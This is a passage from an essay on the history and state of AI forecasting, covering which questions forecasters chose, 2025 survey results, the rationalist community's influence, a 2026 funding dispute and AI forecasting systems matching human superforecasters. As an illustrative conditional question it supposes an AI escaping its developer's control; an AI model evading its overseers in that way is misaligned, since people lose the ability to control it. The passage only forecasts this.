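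The two groups also look closer on smaller disasters. In a survey from May and June, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The 10% is near the 12% from 2022, but the newer panel is a different and broader group, so the similarity doesn't show that the same experts kept their views.

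In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). After talking to institute staff, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the next job was to learn how far this success carries over to less traditional questions, including the kind of conditional questions that cruxes depend on. Rosenberg expects AI to help in the search for cruxes because it can keep going after the first few hundred, when a person would get bored.

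## Which questions the forecasters chose, and which they left out

In searching for cruxes, Rosenberg treated the choice of question as a research problem. Most questions about AI were chosen more casually. PredictionBook users entered whatever claims interested them, and Metaculus users proposed questions for moderators to edit. For tournaments and surveys, a small group of organisers usually wrote the questions.

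Two of those surveys each ask for forecasts of a single year. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the 2025 survey and produced the 2026 survey with the AI Futures Project.

| List | Number of AI questions | Main subjects | When answers fall due | What settles them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictionBook | No full count; 12 in Gwern's record | General AI by a given year | From 2018 to about a century ahead | Any user's judgement |
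| Metaculus, around 2021 | 259 | AGI dates, benchmarks, hardware, numbers of papers | Weeks to decades | Written criteria |
| 2022 tournament | Some of 172 | Benchmarks, training costs, AGI, catastrophe, extinction | 2024 to 2100 | Published results; other forecasters' answers stand in beyond 2030 |
| 2025 survey | 11 | Five benchmarks, four danger ratings, revenue, public concern | End of 2025 | Test scores, OpenAI's ratings, reported revenue, a Gallup poll |
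| 2026 survey | – | Benchmarks, revenue, uplift, public opinion | End of 2026 | – |
| LEAP | New questions in each survey | AI progress, science, adoption, AI research, AGI dates, disasters | 2026 to 2100 | Published figures or the panel's own opinion |

"Uplift" is how much more people can do with AI's help. The Metaculus count comes from Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, which found 169 questions in the site's main AI category and 90 more in a separate AI section.

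Every list after PredictionBook's includes questions about benchmarks, and most include AGI dates. Questions about revenue came later. Jobs get less attention, and the few people who answered Metaculus's employment question were forecasting the years after AGI. Four of the eleven questions for 2025 asked how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models, but none asked how many people AI had already harmed, for example through fraud or a wrong decision about a loan. The Metaculus list is long and may well include a few questions about present harms, so the gap is certain only for the eleven-question survey.

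### Questions that are easy to score

A score needs an outcome, and a benchmark supplies one cheaply. Somebody runs the test and publishes a percentage, and the question can close.

In 2023 Sempere complained that AI forecasting had become less relevant to decisions. The first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress were how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, what share of US output would come from software and information services, and how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. Public data can settle all three, but it is hard to think of anyone whose decisions depend on the answers. Sempere suggested asking whether a particular safety research programme would succeed, or how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own AI grants, but conceded that these might be worse forecasting questions.

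A shortage of willing customers may not have been the main problem. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes cases in which decision-makers seemed interested but forecasters produced nothing useful for them. The possible successes it describes include Covid forecasts for El Paso's city government and Virginia's health department, both of which had a specific problem to deal with.

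AI's effect on jobs is hard to turn into a forecasting question. Total employment is easy to look up, but you can't tell from the total how much of a change AI caused. Asking what share of existing work AI has automated can miss cases where a new product replaces the old work. A restaurant owner, for example, may design a new menu that machines can handle instead of replacing the cooks with machines. Sempere compares this to portable music players, which gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls.

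Even forecasts on precisely worded questions failed for incidental reasons. Dillon found some that failed because nobody seemed to have attempted the benchmark, or because a team had met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted its work to a journal, which the question also required. Forecasts on another question were far off because Bitcoin miners had pushed up the price of graphics chips. A man who had written many overdue AI questions said he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but he still hadn't done so eighteen months later.

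Sixteen of the numerical questions in Dillon's sample had resolved and were clearly relevant to the speed or safety of AI. For each one, forecasters had given a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, so about eight answers should have fallen inside their ranges. Only two did, both on questions about how many papers researchers would publish, which forecasters can mostly predict by continuing the trend. Eight answers pointed to faster or less safe progress than expected, and eight pointed to slower or safer progress. Together, these results suggest that the forecasters were overconfident but had no consistent bias about speed.

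The yes-or-no questions that resolved all covered less than a year, and half covered 77 days or less. Only 7 of the 41 questions that asked for a date had resolved. Forecasters are therefore scored mostly on questions that close within a few months, although most public attention goes to questions that may stay open for decades.

### Catastrophes, AGI and deadlines

The question writers' concerns explain the absence of present harms better than any difficulty in scoring does. Police could count reports of fraud with a cloned voice, and the figure would be available within a year. Defining such a fraud would take some care, but surely less than defining AGI.

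Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 2025 survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". About half the survey covers benchmarks related to AI research. For anyone who expects AI to take over that research, strong results on a programming test are an early sign of danger, and such tests are also easy to score.

Some of the drier questions in the 2022 tournament (XPT) also bear on AGI dates. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar compared participants' answers with the figures Epoch AI had put into a model of AI timelines. Epoch AI expected spending on training to grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%, and the experts' 6% to 20%. Over seven years, growth of 34% a year multiplies spending by almost eight, while growth of 11% roughly doubles it. Different spending forecasts can therefore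 shift the predicted date of AGI by many years.

LEAP's organisers asked about a wider range of topics. The panel's first three surveys covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI adoption and its social effects, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The fourth focused on the worry behind *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the organisers designed that survey's questions around the idea that AI could improve AI and set off an explosion of capabilities.

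Forecasters who worry about existential risk care about questions that are hard to score. Sempere points out that questions about human disempowerment resolve only when it is too late to use the answer. If AI brings enormous wealth, a prize for having predicted it will be worth very little, so a forecaster who wants the prize should bet on outcomes in which money still matters. If a high forecast persuades people to prevent a disaster, the forecast will look wrong. An organiser can ask for the probability of disaster if nobody takes precautions, but can't resolve that question once somebody has taken them.

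Two people who bet need a day on which one of them pays, so they turn a trend into a threshold and a date, as Barnett and Besiroglu did with their list of milestones. This discards information about how far the result was from the threshold. A bet that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pass $16 billion by the end of 2025 would have paid the same at $17 billion as at the actual $30.4 billion. But people wrote "general AI by 2030" on PredictionBook with no money at stake, so bets can't be the only source of the habit of setting deadlines.

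### Attempts to write better questions

Sempere's colleague Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" that forecasters had used. LessWrong members tried both putting a lot of work into a precise definition when writing a question and accepting that people would be forecasting slightly different things.

The AI Forecasting Dictionary, published in 2019, was a set of shared definitions for terms that often came up in questions about AI, so people could write new questions without defining those terms again. Its companion project, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, was a group of people with technical knowledge of AI who would judge how questions resolved. Such a group makes it possible to ask questions that no published score could settle, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology. LEAP's AGI question has the same strength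 and weakness, because it depends on what most of the panel would say.

A LessWrong thread in 2020 took the looser approach and invited members to post graphs of when they expected human-level AGI. Graphs can show disagreements that aren't visible in a single year. Two people may both have a median of 2045, but one may think AGI within ten years quite likely while the other almost rules it out. The thread was a good way to find out what members believed and why, but it would be hard to judge later who had been right, because two people could post the same graph with different machines in mind.

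The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had started CSET-Foretell, asked several overlapping questions about a topic and combined the answers into an index to avoid relying on a single definition. Sempere liked the method but noted that it costs more and that forecasters can find answering several near-identical questions dull.

Sempere and Yagudin also helped the consultancy Arb Research identify important questions about AI. Metaculus used some of them in its Future of AI series, whose subjects include safety teams at AI companies and the European Union's AI Act. These subjects are more closely tied to decisions than a count of papers is.

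McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method of finding questions whose answers would change people's minds. Experts build a simple network of questions, in which the chance of the final outcome depends on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and considers two questions:

- A benchmark question has a 90% chance of a yes. A yes would move the estimate to 10.5%, and a no would move it to 5.5%.
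- A question about whether an AI will escape its developer's control has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would move the estimate to 30%, and a no would move it to 5%.

Learning the answer to the benchmark question would change the estimate by an average of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 8 for the other question, but a scoring rule would apply to both questions in the same way.

### What happened in the 2025 survey

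AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

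The organisers asked about those two beliefs as background and did not score them. The definition varies between accounts. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a machine that does every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than people, while Epoch AI's account includes every task, apparently even physical ones.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
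|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
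| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exact, but many respondents had new information to help them. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, already more than earlier respondents had expected by the end of 2025. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 275 had forecast after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

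The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents, though they took AI more seriously than most people, expected revenue only to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected start. Revenue actually grew to 4.8 times its old level.

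Respondents overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming it as the country's most important problem to reach 2%, about where education and crime stood in April 2025, but it barely rose. Some had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to cause a surge.

The organisers had chosen to settle the danger-rating questions using OpenAI's own rating system. This proved a weakness when OpenAI replaced the system in April 2025 and dropped persuasion as a category, so nobody could resolve that question. The other three resolved yes. The median forecasts had been 60% for a higher cybersecurity rating, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters'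 skill.

The weapons forecast shows why forecasters need to read a question's terms closely. Many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to help develop a truly novel threat. They were probably right, but a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" risk by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. By Epoch AI's account, GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been luck. People with short timelines had generally forecast higher scores on the benchmarks, including FrontierMath. But someone can expect high benchmark scores and still have long timelines. Erdil, for example, doubts that high scores mean AI is close to doing most jobs.

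The AI Futures Project noted that a group with a median date of 2030 had been about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that AI was on track for 2030. The "naively" is needed because people with later dates had been about as accurate, so a year of benchmark results gave readers very little evidence about which group was right on the question they cared about most.

Project staff also did well as individuals. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of the 413, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They did worst, relative to other forecasters, on the programming and machine-learning tests, where they expected too much progress. Lifland kept his forecasts anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method.

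Epoch AI concluded that forecasters needed more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory. The 2026 survey's uplift questions start to address that need. People who think benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness should answer these questions differently from people who don't.

### Forecasting as a community practice

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They say four practices sustain it: community-building through web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Ahmed presented the research at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, whose seminar notice calls these practices "mutually reinforcing".

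Forecasts of AGI could draw in people who then make similar forecasts. A forecast of AGI by 2030 gives a student a reason to change career now. The student may then join a safety group, read its forums and add another short-timeline forecast to the next survey. Two facts fit this account. 80,000 Hours both advises people on careers and publicises forecasts of AGI, and dozens of new forecasters appear to have joined a Metaculus question in 2022 because of alarm on LessWrong.

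In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the paper. Ahmed had noticed a tightly clustered community at AI events for years, and became interested in what would happen when the FTX fortune reached it and how its ideas spread beyond it. She said some computer science professors had taken FTX money as an ordinary grant, without asking what project it belonged to.

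A belief can hold a community together and still be true, so the paper's argument doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. Forecasting also gives outsiders an unusually good chance to catch the community's mistakes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though the sample was tiny and Navaie coded it alone. By contrast, a Gallup poll showed that the 2025 respondents were wrong about public concern.

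That defence applies only to questions that resolve. Nobody outside the community can check a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in the same way, and Ahmed and colleagues' critique is strongest here. A forecaster who spends years among people who give similar numbers may come to see those numbers as normal, and no result will correct that impression.

Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers lose time on speculative risks when they could be working on problems with testable solutions. If those problems do have testable solutions, they should also suit forecasters. A question about whether a new rule will reduce wrongful benefit decisions within two years would give forecasters quick feedback and help policymakers decide whether to keep the rule.

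### Who else would have asked these questions?

Funders may simply have asked for AGI dates and extinction odds. They can certainly steer forecasters. The FTX Foundation supplied three of the five questions that Samotsvety answered in 2022, and LessWrong members who joined the Good Judgment Project forecast world politics, as IARPA wanted.

But PredictionBook users were forecasting general AI long before the FTX Foundation existed, and Aguirre started Metaculus partly to serve an organisation that worried about AI. Funding is probably a better explanation of why some of these questions later received months of paid attention than of why people first asked them. The money also came largely from philanthropists who shared the community's concerns, so funding and culture are hard to treat as separate causes.

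The other possibility is that anyone who expected AI to have enormous effects would ask much the same questions. Some evidence supports this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing other people's, to decide which questions and methods deserved priority. It included a separate section on AI timelines. Politicians have also shown interest. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests at an AI forum in turn for their probability of doom. But the idea of estimating that probability had been circulating for years by then, so Schumer may have picked up the question from the people he invited.

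Economists are a better test, because they can expect large effects from AI and still choose their own questions. Karger (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, begins with whether automation will raise long-run growth and what will happen to employment and wages. Moll and MacAskill bet on output per person. Expecting AI to matter a great deal seems to lead as naturally to questions about growth and wages as to questions about extinction. The emphasis on extinction therefore probably owes more to the community than to that expectation, even if the interest in AGI dates does not.

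The six lists can't show how much more, because they share too many authors. Lifland worked on Samotsvety's forecasts and the 2025 survey, and Rosenberg worked on both the tournament and LEAP. A fairer comparison would need lists from people who expected just as much from AI but had no connection with LessWrong or effective altruism. Ahmed and colleagues don't make that comparison, because they chose to study one community in depth and mostly left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers.

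## What the cases share, where they differ, and who deserves the credit

The six cases share people and funders as much as the question lists share authors, but LessWrong's role varies a lot. In the last column below, "documented" means that somebody involved described the connection in writing. "Likely" means that the evidence is indirect, such as the burst of new forecasters on a Metaculus question in 2022, and "assumed" means that there is little more to go on than shared interests.

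| Case | Who started it | Who set the questions | Who paid | Link to LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictionBook | Tricycle Developments, LessWrong's host | Its users | Apparently Tricycle | Documented |
| Public bets on AI | The bettors | The bettors, after bargaining | The bettors, if money was at stake | Documented for Yudkowsky and Christiano; Caplan and Tabarrok came from economics |
| Good Judgment Project | Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues | IARPA | IARPA | Documented for a few volunteers, assumed for anything more |
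| Metaculus | Two physicists and a data scientist | Its users, with moderators | Largely philanthropists | Likely for many AGI forecasters, assumed for the founding |
| Samotsvety, AI Futures Project, Epoch AI | Contest forecasters, a former OpenAI employee, a student and his volunteers | Mostly the groups themselves | Donors, including Open Philanthropy for Epoch AI | Documented for several members, likely for others |
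| 2022 tournament | Tetlock's research team | The organisers | Open Philanthropy | Assumed; the documented link is to effective altruism |

Only PredictionBook grew directly out of LessWrong, and hardly anyone used it regularly. The Good Judgment Project produced the best evidence on how to forecast well, and it took little from LessWrong except some volunteers. So it is hard to argue that the site taught everybody else to forecast. But its readers and writers are more prominent in the projects closer to AI, most visibly in the bets and *AI 2027*.

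The last three cases also share a funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). This makes similarities between them harder to interpret. If Metaculus and the 2022 tournament both had questions about AGI, one team may have copied the other, or both may have known what their funder cared about.

### Forecasting before 2006

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter guessed that the movement would have no culture of forecasting without Yudkowsky. Another disagreed, saying that other people had done much of the work before Yudkowsky began writing his essays for Overcoming Bias in 2006.

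Hanson is the reply's main example. In 1990 he presented a paper on betting on scientific theories, and a journal published a version in 1995. By 2000 he had proposed "futarchy", a form of government that would use betting markets to choose policies for reaching goals set by voters. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a market on events in the Middle East that Hanson helped design, but cancelled it in 2003 after senators objected to betting on terrorism.

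The reply dates Long Bets to 2003, but the site's first bet is from 2002. In that bet, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wagered against the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity. The two men wrote detailed rules for the test. People were therefore making public bets about human-level AI, with a deadline and something like resolution criteria, seven years before LessWrong opened.

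Tetlock had started even earlier, in the 1980s, when he noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected experts' predictions, waited to see which came true, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, which showed that the experts had done barely better than chance.

The reply also cites Jason Matheny, whose career is harder to assign to one side. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Hanson was an affiliate, before he joined IARPA and ran the programme behind its forecasting tournament. The programme began in 2010 and the tournament in 2011. LessWrong was so new at the time that it probably had little influence on the design.

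Matheny went on to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose contest brought Samotsvety together, and later to lead RAND, which took over the contest. He therefore helped create both the tournament that Tetlock's team won and the contest that Samotsvety won.

Matheny's path supports the view that effective altruists would have found forecasting without Yudkowsky, but he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had close ties to the rationalists and sponsored Overcoming Bias in the blog's early years. He may have got the idea there, but that is only a guess. Hanson's affiliation with the institute is weak evidence that he persuaded Matheny, and DARPA's cancelled market shows that US officials had already come across the idea elsewhere.

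### Who spread the habit

The dates show who had the ideas first, but not who persuaded effective altruists and AI researchers to use them. Yudkowsky's defender accepted much of the reply. Partly after finding many familiar names in online discussions from 1996 to 1999, the defender now expected that much of the culture would have appeared anyway. The defender still thought Yudkowsky was probably most responsible for the culture taking hold, and doubted that effective altruists would have had a strong connection to Hanson without Yudkowsky.

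Someone else had discovered Yudkowsky through Hanson. The defender answered that this was much less common than the reverse, but neither had a count.

Another participant said Yudkowsky had played no part in their habit of giving probabilities. They gave almost all the credit to Tetlock and Caplan, and thought Nate Silver and the physicist David MacKay had also done more than Yudkowsky to encourage that sort of thinking among effective altruists. The participant had never read Yudkowsky's main essays and suspected that rationalists overestimate their own influence. One more person reported the same experience.

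These recollections are useful, but people usually know which books and blogs they read, not where those writers got their ideas. Caplan was Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky shared a blog with him. Some people who credit Caplan and some who credit Yudkowsky may therefore have been influenced by Hanson without knowing it.

Individual histories differ too. Morendil went from an essay by Yudkowsky to PredictionBook and then to the Good Judgment Project, a very clear case of rationalist influence. Mary Pat Campbell found the same project through a radio story.

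People who built forecasting organisations can also tell the history of forecasting without LessWrong. Inkling Markets' founder started the company in 2006 through Y Combinator, a startup programme, to run prediction markets inside companies and governments. Rosenberg's short history of the field starts with Tetlock and his colleagues, who showed that better forecasts were possible. Other people then built platforms, and efforts to make forecasts directly useful to decision-makers mostly came in the last few years.

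Rosenberg works with Tetlock, so he naturally starts there. But he also says he entered the field largely because many people were making intense claims about what AI would soon do to the world, and he wanted to examine them rigorously. At least some of those claims came from people close to LessWrong, though his method came from psychology.

### The 2026 argument over funding

Marcus Abramovitch, who won the bet against an AI market crash, was the top forecaster on Manifold for about a year and made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, a real-money market. He would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, but he argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists should stop paying for it.

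He put their spending at nearly $100 million. He didn't itemise that total, but it is plausible. He said the Forecasting Research Institute had received tens of millions and Metaculus was getting millions a year. A commenter said Coefficient Giving's forecasting fund alone gave $15.9 million in 2025.

Abramovitch could point to hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities, but knew of no comparable result from forecasting. He thought forecasting kept getting funded because it had become part of the culture, like living in group houses. In his view, it is fun, lets people be right when others are wrong, and feels like work. He argued that if funders really wanted the answers, they would pay teams of forecasters or subsidise markets on important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools.

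The cultural explanation is probably partly right. Someone pointed out in an earlier discussion that effective altruists were interested in forecasting long before the websites existed, so enjoyment of the sites can't be the whole explanation. IARPA also paid for a large tournament, though it wasn't part of the culture. But that tournament ended after four years, while Abramovitch complains that philanthropists kept paying.

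Rosenberg replied that many of the results are private. He said his institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards and had advised senior US national security officials, but he couldn't share the details. His public examples were citations in the International AI Safety Report and presentations at agencies such as the Congressional Budget Office. He thought it was fair to compare the institute with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure.

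Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. Another critic wondered whether the institute's advice had made the companies' policies worse, since superforecasters tend to think extinction from AI is unlikely. Rosenberg said that this work had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. That answers that worry, but a briefing or a citation still shows only that somebody paid attention, not that they then made a better decision.

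Another reader noticed that Rosenberg's defence rested almost entirely on AI, and concluded that forecasting should compete for funding with other work on AI safety. Rosenberg broadly agreed, and said that most of his institute's funding had gone to AI-related projects. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* accepted much of the criticism of Tetlock-style forecasting, in which many people each spend a little time on a well-defined question. The commenter still expected such forecasts to become more useful as AGI gets closer and important questions become easier to define.

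AI timelines may be the best reply to the charge of no tangible results. In the earlier discussion, one commenter guessed that these forecasts had redirected more charitable money than any other research of the previous few years. They have also affected careers, since 80,000 Hours uses them in its advice. Whether this did any good depends on whether the dates are roughly right, which nobody can know yet.

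The founder of Inkling Markets agreed that few decisions had changed but disagreed about why. Inkling and its successor, Cultivate Labs, had worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. The founder said that clients that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, and that none cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on a forecast could require a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control.

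A software vendor has an obvious reason to blame its customers, but PredictionBook also had the first of those problems, and its users had no managers to please. Aguirre also found that Metaculus helped surprisingly little with making decisions. The founder wanted funders to study how leaders could commit in advance to what they would do at a given probability. If lack of demand is the main problem, that research would be more useful than another platform.

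Coefficient Giving had already closed its forecasting fund when Abramovitch published his post. It says the fund stopped on 30 March 2026 but that key forecasting grants continue through other funds, such as its AI fund. Its notice gives no reason, so we can't treat the closure as a judgment on forecasting. Abramovitch expected forecasting grants to continue at $5 million a year or more. One commenter thought the change would improve the grants because staff would presumably compare them with other ways of reaching the same goals.

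### How AI forecasters compare with people

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several AI agents to research the question, and after five minutes and $8 it gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

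Agreement on one question proves little, and nobody will know the answer until 2040. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares forecasters on many questions that resolve sooner. On its scale, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and the best AI system's as 68.8, with ordinary people at 62.8 and standard language models a little above 61. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.311², or about 0.097.

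The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so people and machines have answered different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for how hard the questions were, but it admits in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". The company has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound.

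Dominus (2026) found another problem with ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the current price before they answer. By 11 August the test had covered 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. A system could therefore do very well on these questions by copying the price, which comes at least partly from human traders.

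Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and bots answer the same new questions and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. Ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, compete as a team against the ten best bots. The scores below are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
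|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score works much like Metaculus's Peer score. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, since *e*^−0.2 is about 0.82. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%, far too small to distinguish from luck.

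This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, though the samples are small. Metaculus used 99 questions for the spring comparison, and the results were consistent with anything from a modest win for the Pros to a smaller win for the bots. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

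Choosing forecasters carefully matters for bots as well as people. Wilson reports that all 274 bots together scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Small crowds of superforecasters had similarly beaten larger ordinary crowds.

AI systems do worse on some of the questions the rationalists care about most. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this law passes, will that happen?"). The experts Alexander spoke to thought that top superforecasters were still ahead. The institute is using the computer game *Freeciv* to test causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

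AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### What is left for people to practise

Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later he had changed his mind, and he now thinks judgement matters less than he once believed. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

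This fits the Good Judgment Project's finding that superforecasters updated their forecasts far more often than other people. If much of their advantage came from hard work, machines can easily do that work. AI forecasting also makes contests less useful for finding talent, because an entrant's ranking may soon reflect which AI system they used.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Near-parity is consistent with their prediction, but also with AI improving steadily and happening to pass the human level now. Alexander expects it to be clear within two years which explanation is right.

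Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. This is already common, since top human forecasters use AI for research. It is less clear how long humans will add anything on ordinary questions.

People may still benefit from making forecasts themselves, even if machines are more accurate. Harford compares leaving a forecast to a machine with having it write an essay, which spares the person the work of thinking the subject through. He also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

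Cheap forecasts also won't help people who ignore them. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. His movement had put a lot of energy and money into this cause. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that such systems probably aren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. He has some grounds for rejecting them, because AI specialists have out-forecast superforecasters on AI, but mostly on benchmarks and not on treaties.
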